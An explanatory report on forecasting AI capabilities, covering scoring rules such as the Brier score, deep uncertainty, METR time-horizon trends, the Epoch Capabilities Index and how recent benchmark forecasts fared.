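# How far near-term AI capabilities can be forecast, and why superintelligence is harder

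## What is being forecast, and what makes a forecast good?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and what will follow. AI companies forecast to plan their spending, governments forecast to plan laws and defences, and a few research groups specialise in it. Forecasters use surveys of experts, websites that pool many people's predictions, models of how much computing power developers will have, and trends extrapolated from past measurements. Some of the quantities they track have changed steadily enough that projecting them a year or two ahead is reasonable. But nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival or effects of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field.

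### Five objects of forecasting

Two people who disagree about "AI progress" are often predicting different things. It helps to keep five apart.

| What people forecast | A question of this kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (computing power, money) | How much computing power will developers put into the largest model of 2027? | Company accounts, chip sales, estimates from electricity use |
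| Benchmark scores | Will any model pass 90% on a named test by December 2027? | Running the test |
| Success at real work | Will a model write a market analysis that an employer would accept as it stands? | The verdict of people who know the work |
| Use in the economy | What share of firms will use AI every week in 2028? | Surveys and usage records |
| Long-run results of superintelligence | Would people still govern themselves fifty years after it arrived? | Only the event itself |

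Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, not how widely people use it. Benchmark scores and success at real work are both evidence of capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation that language models drafted and the researchers checked, uses three broader categories: the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workflows, and the onset of measurable effects on society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The review covers inputs, such as computing power, in a footnote. Inputs are comparatively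 easy to observe, but a given amount of computing power does not determine what the resulting system can do.

Recent evidence favours the finer distinction, because models with high test scores have not always produced usable work. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top score, 166. On the software-engineering tests alone, Astra gets 164 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 167, so which model is best depends on which tests are included. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models, some of them newer, on tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, not even the two models at the top of the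 index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. This is one small employer applying its own standard, so the result should not carry too much weight, but a forecast of index scores would not have predicted it.

Gains in benchmark scores are also only weakly related to growth in use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) grouped a benchmark of professional tasks by business department and compared each department's gain in score with the growth in its use of the strongest models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, which means that score gains accounted for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34 squared). Even a perfect forecast of the scores would have left most of that variation unexplained.

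Sarma and colleagues rate the trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and specific dates and economic forecasts as weak ones. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, so a signal can rate highly without having predicted anything correctly.

### Medians, intervals and scores

A forecast without a probability is hard to evaluate. Suppose a forecaster, Ruth, estimates when an AI system will first keep a small company's accounts for a year without help. Her median is 2031, which means she thinks an earlier date and a later one equally likely. She gives a 10% chance to dates before 2028 and another 10% to dates after 2045, so her 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2045, which a headline giving only "2031" would leave out. The interval is lopsided, as intervals for dates tend to be, because an event can be delayed by decades but cannot happen before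 today.

People also use "median" for the middle answer in a group. If five experts answer 2029, 2031, 2035, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2035, but the average is 2049 because the 2100 answer raises it.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70% of the things Ruth calls 70% likely should happen, and if she gives twenty 80% intervals, about sixteen should contain the true value. If only ten do, she is overconfident and should widen them. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

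A scoring rule turns probabilities and outcomes into a single mark that rewards calibration and sharpness together. The most familiar one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its usual modern form it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Ruth and a bolder colleague, Karl, answer four questions:

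| Question | Ruth | Karl | Did it happen? | Ruth's squared error | Karl's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 60% | 90% | No | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.145** | **0.208** |

Karl came closer on three questions out of four but still has the worse score, because squaring the errors adds a large penalty for one confident miss. Squaring also means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. If Ruth believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she rounds up to 100%, it rises to 0.30.

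Forecasting scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere cites two findings from research on political forecasting. An early study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. In a 2023 paper, experts who forecast "slow-motion variables" 25 years ahead got a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere thinks "isn't terrible". The results probably differ because forecasters can score well on slow-changing variables by predicting little change.

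Scoring has a worse problem with rare events. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. Suppose the first one comes in the fiftieth year. A forecaster who said 0% every year would have scored better than one who said 2% for the first forty-nine years. Even after the catastrophe, their average Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.0200 for the one who said 0% and 0.0196 for the one who said 2%. (The logarithmic score, an alternative, would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty once the catastrophe happened.) Ranking forecasters by their record in years without a catastrophe favours those who rule catastrophes out.

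A forecast can also score well without being much use. Sempere complains that the public questions on AI, such as how many language-processing papers will appear in a decade, are relevant to hardly any decisions. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend conditional questions about how the outlook would change if a government or company took a particular action.

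### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, in its plainest sense, is AI that can do about everything a skilled person can do at a computer. Many writers prefer the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they mean different things by it. The forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to turn the idea into a checkable question, and Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and closely related terms. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under one survey definition, machines must carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. A stricter definition, common in recent models of AI progress, requires them to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten mental abilities drawn from psychology.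 On that measure, GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%.

These choices can affect a forecast more than anything else. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the second target requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but that alone seems too small a difference to explain sixty-nine years. They also note that even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Forecasting websites probably give earlier dates because they need criteria that a referee can check, and checkable targets tend to be narrower and therefore easier to reach.

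*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said the model likely marks the onset of AGI in the charter's sense. Two months later, a successor to that model failed Epoch's employee standard. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, since the charter leaves open which tasks count and how much "most" is. A forecast of "AGI by 2026" could still be judged right or wrong, depending on who scores it.

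This is difficult partly because AI ability is uneven. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system better than people in 80% of domains may be very near human level or very far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20%.

The term "superintelligence" is even vaguer. Sarma and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use it for systems whose cognitive abilities substantially exceed human performance across virtually all domains. An evaluator can at least test for human-level AI by giving a person and a machine the same job, but nobody has agreed how far a system must exceed human performance to count as superintelligent, or how people would grade work that none of them could do.

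### Ordinary and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds, either by calculating them, as with dice, or by counting, as when an insurer looks up how many similar houses burned down last year. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count.

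Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are fairly easy to check, as an insurer's are. Developers release many models, there are many tests, and results arrive within months, so a forecaster can find out whether her 80% intervals contain the result about 80% of the time. Human-level AI would arrive only once, and no forecast of it has resolved, at least by any criterion the field accepts. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90% on a named exam may not be well calibrated on when machines will match people. Sempere suggests one reason, which is that assuming "things will change more slowly than you think" works very well for short-range questions but may be ruinous for long-range ones, and forecasters often can't tell where their habits came from. Scoring also gives forecasters little incentive on some questions. For example, a prize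 for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth for all would be worth little by the time it was paid.

The more severe condition is called deep uncertainty, and its standard definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that describes how a system works, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. With AI, people may also be unable to list the possible outcomes.

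Some would reply that a probability is only a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything. Sempere sees good theoretical grounds for this Bayesian view, but objects that it describes a reasoner with unlimited computing power whose hypotheses already include the true one. He suspects that for AI the true one is missing, and notes that observers, including specialists in the dangers of AI, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He still wants people to use probabilities, since the usual alternative, planning around scenarios, may assume even more about how events will unfold. Sarma and colleagues lean the other way and would have officials treat forecasts mainly as a source of scenarios to prepare for. A 30% forecast is a tested claim about the world when it comes from someone with hundreds of resolved forecasts of the same kind, but a 30% on the effects of superintelligence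 only reports what one person believes. It can still be useful, for instance to see whether that person's mind is changing.

### The strongest systems in early December 2026

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and the last of Google's Gemini 4 models to 18 November. These systems write software, operate ordinary computer programs and draft professional documents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as its model for "your hardest projects". Most of the published scores are the developers' own. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. OpenAI reports 62.5% for Astra on questions about real spreadsheets, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which also says that Astra answered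 correctly on all five attempts. The system card, OpenAI's safety document for the release, rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High", a step lower, for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released externally with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, according to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Independent testers report more mixed results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. However, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated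 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

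## How is past progress turned into a forecast?

Most short-range forecasts of AI capability extrapolate trends. A forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it into the future. Fitting the curve is easy compared with finding a measure that means the same thing for a model from 2019 and a model from 2026. Developers began by measuring how well a model predicts text. Forecasters have since turned to test scores, the time people need to do the tasks models are tested on, and indexes that combine dozens of tests.

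### From computing power to test scores

Language models learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Training loss measures how bad those predictions are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%, over many orders of magnitude. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. This changed the recommended balance of model size and text, but loss remained just as predictable. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

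Forecasting a model's loss isn't enough to forecast its score on a given task. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, most of which have nothing to do with, say, chemistry, so two models with the same loss can differ a lot in their ability at chemistry. Many tasks also require a chain of correct steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, the success rate is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Gradual improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

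OpenAI used results from smaller models to predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems, and the prediction was good. But on one reasoning test, where earlier models had done worse as they grew, GPT-4 reversed the trend. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for reaching right answers. This can raise test scores without making the model better at predicting text. Forecasters therefore mostly estimate what models will be able to do by extrapolating measured performance.

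### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Extrapolating a raw percentage quickly gives impossible scores. In the data that accompany Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a small model with an index of 138.81 scored 8% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and a better one with an index of 141.96 scored 19%. A straight line through those two points gives 103% for GPT-6 Astra, which has an index of 166, and −23% for a model with an index of 130.

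The standard remedy is to extrapolate the logit of the score instead:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a right answer. As p goes from 0 to 1, the logit goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a straight line in logits never produces an impossible percentage. The two FrontierMath scores have logits of −2.44 and −1.45. A line through them gives possible scores of 99.8% at an index of 166 and 0.5% at 130, though two points are far too few for a serious forecast.

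The line becomes an S-shaped logistic curve when converted back into percentages, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Successive steps of 1 on the logit scale take a score from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so a rise from 95% to 98% can represent as much progress as a rise from 50% to 73%.

The logit scale also magnifies noise near the ends. On a test with 100 questions, one more right answer moves the logit by 0.04 if the score was 50%, but by 0.70 if it was 98%. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive to a narrow range of ability, and that mixing difficulties widens this range but leaves few questions at each level.

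The formula needs adjusting when the lowest and highest realistic scores are not 0 and 100%. On a four-option test, guessing gets 25% on average, and errors in the answer key might limit even a perfect model to 95%. The forecaster should then use ln((p − 0.25) / (0.95 − p)), which is zero at 60%, the midpoint between those limits. If the forecaster leaves the ceiling at 100%, the projection will eventually include scores that no model can get.

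Measuring a long trend requires one scale that covers both easy and hard tasks, because a single benchmark can track progress only for a short time. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to tell them apart. A test hard enough for today's models gives every old model a zero. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that forecasters can't project scores on the tests that will challenge future models, because nobody has written those tests yet.

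### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures tasks by how long they take people. Its 170 tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. The longest task takes thirty hours.

They then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts don't count, although almost half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and used their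 own estimates.

Next, each AI model tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the inverse of the logit, so it turns any number into a probability, and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

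The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × e^(−1.386/β) because the logit of 80% is 1.386. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, and it should succeed at 20% of ten-hour tasks. The fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The two horizons doubled at nearly the same pace in the original data, every 204 and 207 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) derives a rule of thumb from this. If a model can do a task half the time now, a model about two doublings later can do it 80% of the time. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 14 months. The rule may not have held. Readers who discussed the early 2026 results under the forum post *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon was growing more slowly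 than the 50% horizon, but they based this on only a few models.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the material. When METR gave contractors some repairs to its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

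The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this plot means the horizon is growing exponentially, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings. Linear and hyperbolic curves, which METR also tried, fitted worse. METR rejected a logistic curve because growth had not yet begun to slow, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

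### The published horizons

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and tested 14 models again. These are some of the results from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), in minutes:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | Confidence interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
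| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The doubling time since 2019 was 196.5 days. It was 130.8 days for models released since 2023 and 88.6 days for those released since 2024.

These rates depend on the tasks as well as the models. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks shortened it by about a fifth because they lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Tasks that last eight hours or more matter most for the newest models, but METR had human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks.

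An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate, so the errors for different models are strongly correlated. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's estimate. Estimates for individual models have since become very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR began warning that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

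METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. This doubling time is between the two faster rates from January.

### A projection to the end of 2026

Suppose a forecaster in late 2025 wants to project the 50% horizon to 31 December 2026. She starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. There are 402 days between the dates, so with a doubling time of T days the projection is:

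H = 320 minutes × 2^(402/T)

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time (days) | Doublings in 402 days | Growth | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 2.05 | 4.1 times | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 3.07 | 8.4 times | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 4.54 | 23.2 times | 124 hours |

The results range from about half a working week to three working weeks, depending only on the year the fitted trend begins. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher did a similar calculation at the long-run rate and got somewhat less than 20 hours.

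Curve-fitting alone can't show which window is right, because the choice depends on what caused the acceleration. A long window includes more models, but also years when developers trained them differently. A short window is more relevant if the change in 2024 was lasting, but more misleading if it was temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that it was probably temporary, because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their computing power. The post also allows that AI could instead speed up research enough to increase the pace.

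The starting value adds more uncertainty. At the middle rate, the forecast ranges from 24 to 102 hours, depending on where Opus 4.5's true horizon was within its interval.

Forecasts of dates are much less sensitive to the assumed growth rate. From the same starting point, the horizon reaches a month of work (about 167 hours) in February 2027 at the fastest rate, September 2027 at the middle rate and July 2028 at the slowest. These dates span only about a year and a half, while the fastest and slowest projections of the horizon at the end of 2026 differ by a factor of almost six. People who disagree about dates by a year or two may therefore disagree widely about what AI will be able to do on a particular day.

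Kwa and colleagues' central estimate in 2025 was that AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Starting from o3's horizon and using their doubling time of 207 days would have given December 2028. Their date is later because they projected from the fitted line, and o3 was above it. A forecaster who starts from the newest model assumes that its lead over the trend will last. The 80% interval covers only measurement noise and some choices of method. It leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and ordinary work, to which Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty.

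### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

METR's method needs human times for every task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to use existing benchmarks without timing anyone. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The equation closely resembles METR's, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the scores.

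Overlapping benchmarks make this possible. Take an easy test and a hard one, both with a slope of 1, and three models:

| | Easy test | Hard test | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New model | not tested | 50% | 4 |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's ability is also 0, because it scores 50% on that test. The middle model scores 88% on the easy test, which has a logit of 2, so its ability is 2. It scores only 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be 2 units above the model's ability, at 4. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. The old and new models never took the same test, but they can be compared because the middle model took both tests. The equation also predicts that the old model would score about 2% on the hard test.

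Real benchmarks have different slopes, so the calculation needs many such connections. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairings, and chose the values that minimized the squared errors. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the public index is a rescaled version on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 at its medium setting gets 150. Astra's score of 166 therefore means that it is ahead of GPT-5 by four-fifths of the distance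 between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not that it is 11% more capable than GPT-5.

The largest assumption is that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well, since the equation explains about 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests, and how the leading models compare with people differs across the four. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight in the index without any change in the models.

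### The index as a forecast

Ho and colleagues gave the method no information about dates, but the capability of the best models still rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's rise is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or about 13 to 16 points on the public scale. In autumn 2026, Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, just behind Astra.

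To make the units easier to interpret, the researchers matched capabilities to METR's earlier horizon estimates. The best fit was a horizon in minutes of e^(3.69C − 4.58), which explained 85% of the variation in log horizons. The table sets it against METR's January 2026 measurements:

| Model | Capability (C) | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
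| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 101 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The formula is furthest off for the two Claude models, probably because METR tests mostly software, where Claude models are unusually strong. A rise of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the doubling time is about four months, although the paper's main text rounds it to five. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a similar rule of thumb for the 80% horizon, which doubles with every five points on the public index. He doubts that either measure describes real work.

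Ho and colleagues also backtested their method by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and comparing it with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low. OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The researchers chose this date because it was the hardest one for their method, so the small miss is encouraging. However, this was only one test covering one year, and the researchers already knew the outcome.

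Their own projection runs to October 2028, when the trend would bring capability to about 4.4, a gain comparable to three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. Neither matches 17 weeks, so that figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

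Here too, the forecast depends on which period of data is used. When the researchers fitted a line whose slope could change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Over three years, those two slopes end up about one unit apart, which by the formula is a fortyfold difference in time horizon. The change could be partly noise, since the same procedure found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

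The index also helps show how much of the progress came from computing power. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own shared training recipe, capability rose steadily by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in computing power. Better methods account for the rest of the gains. By the central estimate, they added about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total, and cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. Estimates of that cut range from no improvement to fiftyfold, so even a perfect forecast of computing power would leave future capability very uncertain.

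## How accurate have recent forecasts of AI capabilities been?

The target dates of many AI capability forecasts have now passed. Over the past two years, most forecasters expected too little progress on tests, while company leaders tended to expect too much. No group has clearly done better than a well-chosen trend line. Most of the graded forecasts cover the same burst of progress, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

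### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The contest's combined forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was 50%. Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading pictures.

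Forecasts of MATH performance for the following year were too high. On Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, the community median for *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3% for 2023, with quartiles of 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%.

A larger study began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields. Others were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely they had thought the AI results that occurred:

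| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

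### Four forecasts of one score

FrontierMath allows an unusually clean comparison of forecasts, because four groups predicted the best score at the end of 2025. The first group answered the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). The second was 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades their forecasts. Most were early in their careers and interested in AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The other two groups come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 339 experts each month, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

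| Forecasters | When | Median | 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community (15 people) | February 2025 | 65.7% | 52 to 78.5% |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 40% | |
| Expert panel | Summer 2025 | 31% | 23 to 41% |
| Public | Summer 2025 | 27% | 20 to 35% |

Epoch AI put the result at 40.7%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 40.3% for that model. The survey's forecast was almost exactly right. The small Metaculus group's forecast was far too high, though it later fell to 42.4%. The expert panel's forecast was too low, with the result barely inside the typical expert's interval, and the public's was lower still.

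The experts did worse than the survey, even though they answered last. One probable reason is that they saw a lower starting score. The survey's organisers listed 24%, which OpenAI's o3 had reached in December 2024, while the expert panelists saw 19%, the best result in Epoch AI's own testing. The Metaculus group may have made the opposite mistake by assuming that the jump from 2% to 24% would soon repeat itself.

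The experts' longer-range forecasts missed by much more. Their median forecast was 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. That exceeds the median expert's 75th-percentile forecast for 2030, which was 93%. The public had expected 50% by then.

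Todd, who sits on the panel, was more optimistic than most of its members, but his forecast was still too low. He says he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but the panel asked only about 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the figure was probably for 2025. He attributes the error partly to thinking in percentage points, which makes forecasts too low when a score is still near zero.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* also counted every problem that any model had solved at least once. These made up 57% of the problems, at a time in 2025 when the best single run scored 29%. The 57% was a better guide to the coming year than the 29%, but it described only the models of the time, and later ones scored well above it.

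### Errors in both directions

The AI Digest survey covered four other benchmarks, and the errors varied in both size and direction:

| Benchmark | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
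| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

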